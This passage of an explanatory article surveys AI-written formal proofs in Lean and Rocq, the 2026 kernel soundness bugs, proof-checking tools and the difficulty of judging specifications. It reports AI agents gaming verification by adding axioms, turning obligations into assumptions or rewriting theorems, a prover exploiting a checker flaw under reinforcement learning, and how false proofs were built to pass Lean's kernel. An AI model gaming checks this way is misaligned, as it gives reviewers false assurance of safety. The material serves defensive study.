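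The guarantee gets weaker closer to the hardware. The compiler, the task software, the hardware tools and the simplified claims total about 22,200 lines of Lean. But in the first submitted version of the chip, only 288 of its 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs checked in Lean. The other 614 came from hardware code that agents had written directly. SAT solvers then compared versions of the circuit. This comparison can catch errors in translation but not a mistake in the original design.

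The project kept a log of errors from two weeks of its mathematical work, with entries numbered up to 256. The errors included outdated citations and claims broader than the evidence allowed. Hickey contrasts these with "zero incorrect proofs" in the record, but a working kernel guarantees that anyway. The log is more informative because it shows how much went wrong in the parts of the process that the kernel could not check.

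Hickey is a specialist who built an earlier proof system and does not claim that others would get the same results. Still, the project is good evidence that one expert can now attempt work that would once have required a team.

### Proofs that mainly find bugs

Some projects produce a great deal of proof without verifying the software people run. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython into Lean, line by line, and prove facts about the copies. One function calculates how many numbers a range contains. For numbers from `lo` up to but not including `hi`, in positive steps, its formula is

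1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step,

where the division discards any remainder. With lo = 0, hi = 10 and step = 3, the result is 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy also has to reproduce how C handles numbers beyond 2⁶⁴, because that is where a simple formula can go wrong.

The agents test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A second agent then reviews the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, about 16% of CPython. The project had 613,318 lines of Lean and had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for problems that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

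If a copy differs from the original in some rare case that the tests missed, the theorem about that case may be false of Python itself. The bugs can be confirmed without relying on the copy, because anyone can run the real program and see whether it crashes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same distinction about an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Cherny had Opus 5.5 formalise part of Anthropic's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run does not show that the remaining code is correct.

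AI agents wrote the compression program lean-zip in Lean and proved it correct, and then somebody used Claude to fuzz it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports no memory errors in the application code across 105 million runs. The fuzzing did find two bugs, both in parts the proofs did not cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

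### What these reports can show

Anyone with the published files can run the kernel on them, so readers need not trust Anthropic or Paraskevopoulou to accept that agents can produce large proofs. A single success is enough to show that such proofs can be produced without people writing them. The reports are much weaker evidence of how often agents succeed and how much labour they save.

Most of the operators were experts. Paraskevopoulou had helped develop the compiler and its earlier proof, and Hickey had spent years building proof systems. They could recognise a bad definition or explain a missing argument in a sentence. A novice might get the same proof if the agent made no serious mistakes, but the Galois report shows how much expertise can matter when the agent does make one.

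None of the projects had a control group. Philipp and Paraskevopoulou each compared the agent with an earlier human effort, but the people and tasks differed. Category Labs, which builds blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 writing a Rocq proof by hand that accepted transactions can pay their fees. The company would "not be surprised" if current agents could do over 95% of that proof automatically, but this is a guess, since nobody has repeated the work.

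People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. The Galois post cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which software developers thought AI tools had made them faster, but measurements showed they were slower. That study used much older models, so its result may no longer hold for coding. That the developers misjudged their own speed is still a reason to want logged hours, but most of these projects give only elapsed time.

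Successful projects are also more likely to be published, because someone whose agent produced nothing useful in a month has less reason to write about it. Philipp reports completing every module attempted, and the only failure was a brief attempt to have the agent prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The success rate in these reports is therefore weak evidence of a new team's chances.

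The accounts agree more closely about what people still do. Philipp, Hickey, and Ioannidis and colleagues all had people review specifications. This finding is better supported than any one estimate of the speed-up because it comes from projects that used different tools and worked on different kinds of software. For a cryptography project described in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal had Claude formalise the main theorems from thirty pages of new arguments. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for thorough peer review.

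The table compares the projects reported in the most detail. Flat-rate subscriptions make some model costs hard to determine. The clearest figure is €150 for secunet's three modules.

| Project | Guarantee | Size | Time and model cost | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galois, 2025 | Theorems from one paper, about half finished | 2,535 lines of Lean | Probably slower than by hand | Directed each step and untangled conceptual errors |
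| Paraskevopoulou | One compiler step preserves what programs do | About 6,000 lines of Rocq proof | 94.5 hours, on a subscription | Chose the template and goals, explained hard cases |
| Philipp | Mostly no run-time errors, with some functional correctness | 77,700 lines of code, 49,280 obligations | €150 for three modules | 16 hours of supervision for the same three |
| Hickey | Compiler and task software checked in Lean, chip only partly | About 22,200 lines of Lean | Five weeks, on consumer subscriptions | Set objectives, made design decisions, read theorems |
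| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 programs exit normally on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million lines of Rocq | A few weeks | Set up the conversion of tests into theorems |
| Leip (Zellic and V12) | An x86 program ends as specified if it reaches `main` | One complete program, including glibc start-up | About six weeks | Gave expert guidance on the model and proofs |

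## Whether the proof checker can be relied on

Nobody could read the 180 million lines of Rocq that Claude wrote for the fuzz-test theorems. People accept the proofs because a kernel has checked them. Kleppmann makes the usual argument that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, and Kleppmann adds that it is verified, which makes it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past it. Aria depends on the same reasoning, since its harness uses Rocq to check whatever proof the language model writes.

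Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but the rest of the argument for relying on the checker is weaker. In July 2026, a false proof written with AI help passed both Lean's kernel and an older version of an independent checker, and AI models found three more ways to get Lean to accept a false proof in the following month. All the bugs have been fixed, and a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger one. But they show that a checker needs extra protection when the proof comes from a system that tries enormous numbers of proofs and keeps whatever passes.

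### Checking is cheap, within limits

Somebody had to think of the car's invariant, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), but confirming that braking preserves it took one line of algebra. Similarly, a kernel checks a finished proof object by applying fixed rules to each step, and doesn't have to find the steps.

A single step can still hide a large calculation. The number 2^(2^40) takes a few characters to write, but storing it in binary takes about 137 gigabytes. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), the kernel now rejects numbers larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. Without a limit, a short proof could use up the checker's time and memory, but this alone would not make the kernel accept anything false.

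The most careful checks may also be too slow for some uses. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) proposed an official tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. In the discussion that followed, Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent checker nanoda, said that rechecking a whole project and everything it imports suits high-profile results but not AI training, where a checker has to judge attempts constantly. If developers follow that advice, checking will be weakest in training, where models have the most chances to find a flaw.

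### What the kernel depends on

A small kernel is easier to get right, but the code it depends on must also be correct. Lean's official kernel, a C++ program, runs on Lean's runtime and uses the GMP library to calculate with large numbers. Some versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used one of those versions until August 2026.

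One of the bugs found that summer was in Lean's runtime. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when nothing uses it any more. The counter has 32 bits, so it can count about 4.3 billion references. Forcing it past that limit could make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already freed. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this was enough to get a false proof accepted, even though the code for Lean's logical rules was not at fault.

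Kleppmann remarked that the checker is itself verified, but this was not true of Lean's official kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents another checker, written in Lean so that people can prove things about it, and reports only partial progress on those proofs. More recently, Lean has begun to ship with two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

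A verified kernel is a real improvement, but it solves only part of the problem. Proving that a kernel follows Lean's rules does not prove that the rules are consistent, and the reference lists the soundness of Lean's logic as a separate assumption. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Con-leche is also written in Lean, so it presumably still depends on Lean's runtime.

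### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

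Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes what followed in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported it. Every statement follows from `False`, so the disproof gave no evidence about whether the Collatz conjecture is true. The same method could have "proved" that any program is safe. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report and released a corrected version the same day.

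The bug was in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or S m for some natural number m. Types can have parameters, as in "list of integers", and they can be nested, as in a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. For a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If none of the data's fields mentioned a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. The kernel could therefore accept an expression that made no sense, which could lead to a proof of `False`.

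Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that translates a user's text for the kernel checks those expressions first. The file had to use a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura classifies the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

Nanoda checked the expressions that Lean's kernel skipped, but older versions had an unrelated bug. They failed to check one part of a projection, an expression that takes a single field out of a record. These versions wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel skipped in Kumar's file. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report.

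Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. Other discoveries that summer support Breitner's explanation. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Lean's developers fixed three more that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models and reported.

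### Do checkers fail independently?

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, only about one bad proof in a million will get past both. This calculation is reasonable for accidental mistakes but not for a deliberate search for bugs, because one file can contain a separate trick for each checker. Once someone has found a bug in each and a way to combine them, both checkers accept the file every time. The second checker then roughly doubles the work of finding bugs, rather than making success 1,000 times less likely as the calculation suggested.

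De Moura still thinks that checking proofs with an independent kernel works, since the false disproof in July needed two different bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda. That is a fair reading of the July incident, but one of the August bugs fits his view less well. The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda also accepted the false proof this bug allowed, apparently because of the same mistake.

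The mistake concerned the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One proof of "there is an even number" might use 2 as its example and another might use 4. If a user could extract the example from each proof, equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, so 2 would equal 4. The kernel has a check to prevent such extraction, but it sometimes skipped the check because it did not detect that it was dealing with a statement.

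Another August bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had confirmed a = b and b = c, it also treated a = c as confirmed, even where its own direct test would have failed to show this. The inference is valid for equality, but it made the kernel's answer depend on the order of earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent used this to construct two false proofs.

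The table includes lean4lean, the checker presented in *Lean4Lean*.

| Bug in Lean | Effect on nanoda | Effect on lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (July) | None, but old versions had another bug | Had the same bug |
| Remembered equalities (August) | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Data extracted from proofs (August) | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
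| Overflowing reference counter (August) | None | Written in Lean, so probably exposed |

Lean4lean had the July bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so a separate checker can share the kernel's bugs. Still, for the false proofs in the table, nanoda and lean4lean each seem to catch what the other misses. None is known to have passed the official kernel and up-to-date versions of both checkers. That is a good reason to use all three, although nobody has reported searching for a false proof that passes all of them.

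Running another checker need not take long. The Lean Kernel Arena, which runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, listed a time of 16 minutes for nanoda in November 2026 and 34 minutes for the official kernel. Its entries include checkers written in Haskell, C# and x86 assembly. Using a different programming language protects against bugs in a particular runtime or library, but it doesn't help if two programmers have misunderstood the same rule.

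### Accidental errors and searches

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) notes that all three August bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people only checking their own code. An accidental mistake in a proof will almost certainly not have the peculiar form needed to trigger a kernel bug.

An automated search is more likely than a person to hit a flaw in the proof checker, because it makes many more attempts and selects for whatever the checker accepts. If one attempt in a million hits a flaw, someone who writes a few thousand proofs will probably never see it, but a system that makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once.

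Reinforcement learning makes this worse. A model in training earns a reward for each proof that the checker accepts, so if it comes across a flaw, training makes it more likely to use the flaw again. Rute stresses that this does not require a plan to deceive. It had already happened with a prover from DeepSeek. Some of its proofs used a common Lean tactic, `apply?`, in a way that exposed a bug. Lean reported no error but never added the theorem to its records, so the kernel had not checked it. People had previously believed that only metaprograms could make a theorem bypass the kernel.

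The same kind of search helps the people who maintain checkers. Selsam's reports led to fixes within weeks, and Lean's developers also added a new check on some of the rules that the kernel generates. Each fix is permanent, so anyone who wants to fool the kernel afterwards has to find a new bug. It is too early to say how many bugs are left. There is also no reason to think that other proof assistants are free of them. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other assistants.

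The agents in the software projects described earlier cheated without a kernel bug, by adding axioms, turning obligations into assumptions, or rewriting the theorem. Someone with limited time should probably guard against these methods first.

### False assurance without a kernel bug

A listing of axioms reveals placeholders and added axioms, but a changed statement is harder to detect. In Lean, a file can redefine `+`. Rute gives an example in which `+` on natural numbers becomes multiplication, so "1 + 0 = 0" has a valid proof because 1 × 0 is 0. The file builds without errors, uses no unusual axioms, and passes lean4checker, a tool that runs a project's stored proofs through the kernel again. Lean still prints the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

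The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but readers misinterpret the statement. Names can mislead in the same way. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

Another gap comes from proofs that need a lot of calculation. The kernel calculates slowly, so Lean lets users compile the calculation, run it as ordinary machine code, and accept the answer as an axiom. The trusted base then includes the compiler and all the fast code written to replace slower Lean definitions.

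Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug can lead Lean to accept an invalid proof. While experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company found a function whose compiled version did not match its Lean definition. The function extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an enormously distant position, it should return an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. Lean could therefore "prove" both that the result was empty, using ordinary evaluation, and that it was not, using compiled evaluation. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor put its blue marks beside the theorem.

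Lean's developers fixed the function within five days. The trick would not have fooled anyone who ran `#print axioms`, which listed an extra axiom with "native" in its name. But some legitimate tactics also use compiled evaluation, so this kind of axiom is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove cheating.

Even when a theorem about a program is valid, anyone who runs the program must also trust the runtime. The lean-zip fuzzing described earlier, which Gopinathan ran in April 2026 before he reduced the Collatz file, exposed a runtime bug. The runtime adds 24 bytes of its own data to every byte array and stores sizes as 64-bit numbers. If a program requests an array of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which is too large and wraps around to 23. The runtime would then reserve about 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that gave a false size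 could trigger this.

Every version of Lean up to then had the bug. It did not make lean-zip's main theorem false, since decompressing a compressed file still gives back the original according to Lean's definitions. The second bug Gopinathan found had a simpler cause. It was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That code used the size given in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

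Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, so that Claude would not give up when it saw that the code was verified. The clean result for lean-zip's own code after 16 fuzzers ran for about 19 hours is therefore good evidence that the verification worked where people had applied it.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator, which Reservoir's *Comparator* describes in detail. It works as follows:

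1. A person writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what they can change on the computer. It then exports the results to a simpler format.
4. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on.
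5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for this, through other checkers.

Rute's redefined addition fails at the fourth step because `+` has different meanings in the challenge and the solution. The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can run any code while it builds. Niels Voss pointed out in the discussion with Rute that such code could change what `#print axioms` does.

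An older tool, Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, also compares statements, checks axioms and rechecks the proof with the kernel. It works on files that the user has already built and has no sandbox, so the user has to provide one. It also misses some cases in which fast compiled code replaces a Lean definition, which matters if people will run the program and not just read the theorem.

| Problem | What catches it |
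|---|---|
| A placeholder or an added axiom | Axiom listing |
| Compiled evaluation | Axiom listing; SafeVerify and Comparator reject it by default |
| A theorem that bypassed the kernel | Lean4checker, if the theorem is in the stored file; SafeVerify and Comparator also catch a missing one |
| A changed statement or definition | SafeVerify or Comparator |
| Harmful code that runs during the build | Comparator's sandbox |
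| A bug in one kernel | A second checker, kept up to date |
| A runtime bug in the finished program | None of these; testing may find it |
| A challenge that does not mean what its author intended | None of these; people have to read it |

Comparator alone would not have stopped the July disproof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the bug also affected Comparator, because Comparator used the same kernel unless the user added another. The reference now recommends a "paranoid" setting that uses several kernels.

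Comparator's guarantee also holds only if nobody has already built the solution outside the sandbox, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. A code agent usually builds its proof many times as it works, so a person should keep the challenge where the agent cannot write to it and run the final check on a clean copy.

Comparator is less useful when the prover also has to supply a definition. Suppose a challenge asks the prover to choose an answer, true or false, and prove that "the conjecture holds if and only if the answer is true". The prover could define the answer as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial, and every check would pass. The same weakness applies when an agent writes a program along with its proof, so somebody still has to look at what the agent filled in. *Updates*, by SafeVerify's pseudonymous developer GasStationManager, recommends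 keeping the statements in a separate folder, running both tools on the proofs, and having human experts sign off on the statements. This helps against a correct proof of the wrong statement, which no checker can detect by itself.

### Arithmetic solvers in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X has a kernel of only about 2,000 lines. *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017) proves in both Isabelle and Rocq that the rules of its logic, dL, are sound. But these rules reduce a safety claim to arithmetic over the real numbers, which KeYmaera X sends to an outside solver, usually Mathematica or Z3. It accepts the solver's answer without a proof that its own kernel could check. These solvers are far larger than the kernel, and Mathematica's source code is not public.

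In Isabelle, Sledgehammer avoids this problem by rebuilding an outside prover's proof from Isabelle's own tactics. Something similar is possible for some arithmetic. In the car proof, the worst case for accelerating is s = ε, because

(Aε² + 2εv) − (As² + 2sv) = (ε − s)(A(ε + s) + 2v),

and neither factor on the right is negative when 0 ≤ s ≤ ε, A ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0. A solver might work hard to find this factorisation, but a small kernel can check it by multiplying out. Facts of this kind, called certificates, would let KeYmaera X use an outside solver without trusting it. For harder formulas, though, a certificate can be very large or difficult to find.

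Another approach is to verify the solver itself. In *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues (2021) proved the correctness of a method for removing a variable from a formula when that variable appears at most squared, as s does in the car's inequality. They also ran their program and several established solvers on 378 problems from the literature, and found inconsistencies in some of the established ones.

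*A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Tan and Platzer, 2023) verifies a method that works on every formula of real arithmetic. This could in principle remove outside solvers from the trusted base, but fast solvers get much of their speed from complicated shortcuts that are hard to verify.

Until verified methods are fast enough, a user can send the same formula to both Mathematica and Z3. This should catch most accidental errors in one of them. It would offer less protection against a language model that tries many proofs, because the search could find a formula that both solvers get wrong. GPT-5's proofs about hybrid games relied on Z3 for some arithmetic. There is no sign that GPT-5 exploited a solver error in any of them, but nobody seems to have tested KeYmaera X's solvers with the kind of deliberate AI search that exposed the bugs in Lean.

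## Whether the proved statement means safety

A kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem means the system is safe. Language models often write specifications that don't match what people asked for, and people are not good at noticing. In one experiment, 62 people judged whether formal specifications guaranteed that simulated robots would win a game. They were right 45% of the time, less often than if they had answered "yes" to every question. For physical systems, even a perfect specification is not enough, because the proof is about a model of the system, and the model may leave out whatever causes an accident.

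### How a valid proof can mislead

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, contains a Lean definition called `FermatsLastTheorem`. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the definition because the statement is well-formed.

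A mistake that makes the statement false is fairly harmless. Nobody can prove a false statement without a kernel bug, so anyone who tries will get stuck and may find out why. It is more dangerous when a mistake makes the statement too easy to prove.

In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, autoformalisers were tested on a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One autoformaliser, Kimina, turned this into a Lean theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem is provable even though the step is wrong. All the specially trained autoformalisers in the test silently made changes of this kind, and those that were best at translating correct statements did it most.

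The same can happen in a safety proof. Suppose a company wants to show that the car from earlier sections never exceeds 30 m/s. The claim is

start → [car] v ≤ 30

and there are many ways to prove it without making the car safe.

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible assumption | "Start" requires v > 0 and, through a typo, v < 0 | The theorem holds for every controller, because no car meets the assumption |
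| Assumption that removes the problem | "Start" requires v = 0 and A = 0 | The car obeys the limit because it never moves |
| Requirement built into the physics | The differential equation has the condition v ≤ 30 | The model discards every run in which the car would go faster |
| False assumption | A is 2 m/s² in the model, but 3 m/s² downhill | After half a second of accelerating from 29 m/s, the real car is doing 30.5 m/s |
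| Missing property | The specification is only v ≤ 30 | The car may hit a wall at 29 m/s |
| Misleading name | The file defines "speed" as the average speed since the start | After a long wait in traffic, the car may go at 60 m/s |

Some of these problems are easy to test for. Asking for one example that meets all the assumptions shows whether they can all hold at once. A parked car passes that test, so it is better to ask for an example where the car reaches 29 m/s. To find a requirement hidden in the physics, a reviewer can swap in a controller that always accelerates and try the proof again. If the proof still works, the theorem doesn't depend on the controller. None of these tests would reveal the hill or the wall.

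### Audits of AI-written statements

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to Buzzard, 290 of the theorems have Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4.

OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so the 13% is not an error rate. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. But a reader told that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that Lean has checked the main theorem. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet systematically compared the statements for many of the other papers, though there is no particular reason to expect problems.

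Comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning can take a lot of reading. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Lean's standard mathematics library. The AI company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully.

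Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly, because if the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false and unprovable. This argument applies to errors that make a theorem false, but not to errors that make it weaker, such as defining a family of groups so broadly that it includes things it shouldn't. A missing requirement makes a safety specification weaker, so a successful proof is no evidence that the specification is complete.

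*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines a different mismatch, between a written proof and its Lean version. Its general theorem and its set of examples support quite different conclusions.

The theorem is that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. In a standard ranking of unsolvable problems, the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops) is on the first level, and resolving these ambiguities is above every finite level. Like the undecidability of hybrid systems, the theorem doesn't show that any particular case is hard. A language model may well translate "the train never passes the stop signal" correctly every time.

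The examples are more informative about current AI. In one, a user gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and p(0) is 1. The user asked for this argument in Lean. GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean had checked the theorem but not the user's argument.

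Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean lemma requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

They accept that Lean shows the final theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. For a brake controller, the theorem matters more than the written argument, so these examples are less worrying for safety than for a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma. But the examples would matter to an engineer who relied on the written explanation to decide what could safely be changed.

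In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus had an agent translate graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. They report that 89.5% of the translations compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) covers a case closer to ordinary software work, in which language models wrote specifications after seeing both a written requirement and a program that failed to meet it. Only about a quarter of the specifications from each of three models were correct. Human reviewers judged 15 of 50 GPT-5.5 specifications correct, 8 wrong, 6 too weak and 19 "misled", apparently by the faulty program, while the other two fitted no category. A prover could certify that the faulty program meets a misled specification.

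A language model can also be misled by what it remembers. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to specify how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several machines in agreement. Claude essentially returned the specification from the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, specifications from leading models scored near 100% on syntax and around 46% on matching the real code.

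### Who should write the trusted base?

In Dalal's cryptography project, Claude wrote the definitions and theorem statements as well as the proofs. People spent one to two times as long on the formalisation as on writing the paper, whereas formalising a proof commonly takes ten times as long as writing it out. They spent most of their time on the definitions and statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review.

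Claude often swapped the order of "for every" and "there is". The effect is easy to see with the car:

- For every distance d, there is a braking rate that stops the car within d.
- There is a braking rate that stops the car within every distance d.

The first statement is true, since v²/2d is such a rate, but the second is false for a moving car because no single rate is enough for every distance. Swapping the order of the quantifiers in a conclusion would probably make the proof fail. If the swap were in an assumption, the theorem would be easier to prove but might not apply to any case.

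Claude also defined attackers that were too weak. An attacker in round k of the protocol lacked some of the information a real one would have by then. A proof of security against such an attacker can be valid even if the protocol is vulnerable to a real attack.

Dalal recommends writing the trusted base by hand and using the language model only for proofs. That seems sensible for a definition like the attacker's, because writing it makes a person think about what an attacker knows, whereas someone reading it can easily miss an omission. But people also make mistakes in definitions they write themselves, and a full protocol can need a thousand lines. Dalal's experience also comes from one project with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the balance may differ with newer models.

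The cheating that secunet reported did not appear in this project. When a mistake in the definitions made a theorem weaker, Claude still proved the stronger version from the paper along the way. The work also revealed an error in the paper, which had claimed perfect privacy for a protocol that was only statistically private.

### Can people recognise a bad specification?

All of this advice assumes that a careful reader can tell whether a specification is right. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested that assumption in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for describing how a system should behave over time. For example, G[0,60] p means p is true at every moment from 0 to 60 seconds, and F[0,60] p means p is true at some moment in that period.

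The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification for blue's plans, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plan that meets the specification loses.

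Here is a simple example of the difficulty (not one from the study):

F[0,60](at flag) ∧ F[0,60](at home)

A robot that starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there meets this condition, because it was at home at time 0. So the condition doesn't require blue to fetch the flag and return, though it seems to.

The participants included members of the public and researchers from formal-methods groups. They received instructions on the notation, practice questions with feedback, and money for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 of 30 questions right (45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). Random guessing would give 10, and somebody who judged every specification valid would have scored about 15, because half of them were valid.

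Participants were right more often than not about valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. The second kind of error is worse for safety. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one, instead of looking for a losing plan.

The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English but were not significantly more accurate with it, so the results don't support blaming the notation.

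Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its correlation with the score was 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder, but all were short by industrial standards.

Engineers are probably better at their own work than the experiment suggests. The game was new to all the participants, the stakes were low, and nobody had tools or colleagues to help. Siu and colleagues don't apply the 45% figure to real reviews. The tendency to accept bad specifications is probably more general, though, since they found signs of it in data from an earlier study of students and researchers who already knew a similar logic.

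A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether participants did better with active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through material instead of just reading it. Average accuracy was 65%. Participants who used active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who didn't. The training was brief and the task was new, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from years of practice.

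These studies are unusual in testing people at all. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as understandable to humans, and none had checked this with anyone but their authors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers rated specifications for 14 functions and gave those written by the SpecSyn tool ratings similar to those of the reference versions. But the study did not test whether the programmers could spot a wrong specification, and people who tend to accept specifications may give a wrong one a good rating.

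### Testing a specification

If people are bad at judging formulas, a tool can ask them about examples. Consider two candidate specifications for the flag game, with the time limits left out:

- F(at flag) ∧ F(at home)
- F(at flag ∧ F(at home))

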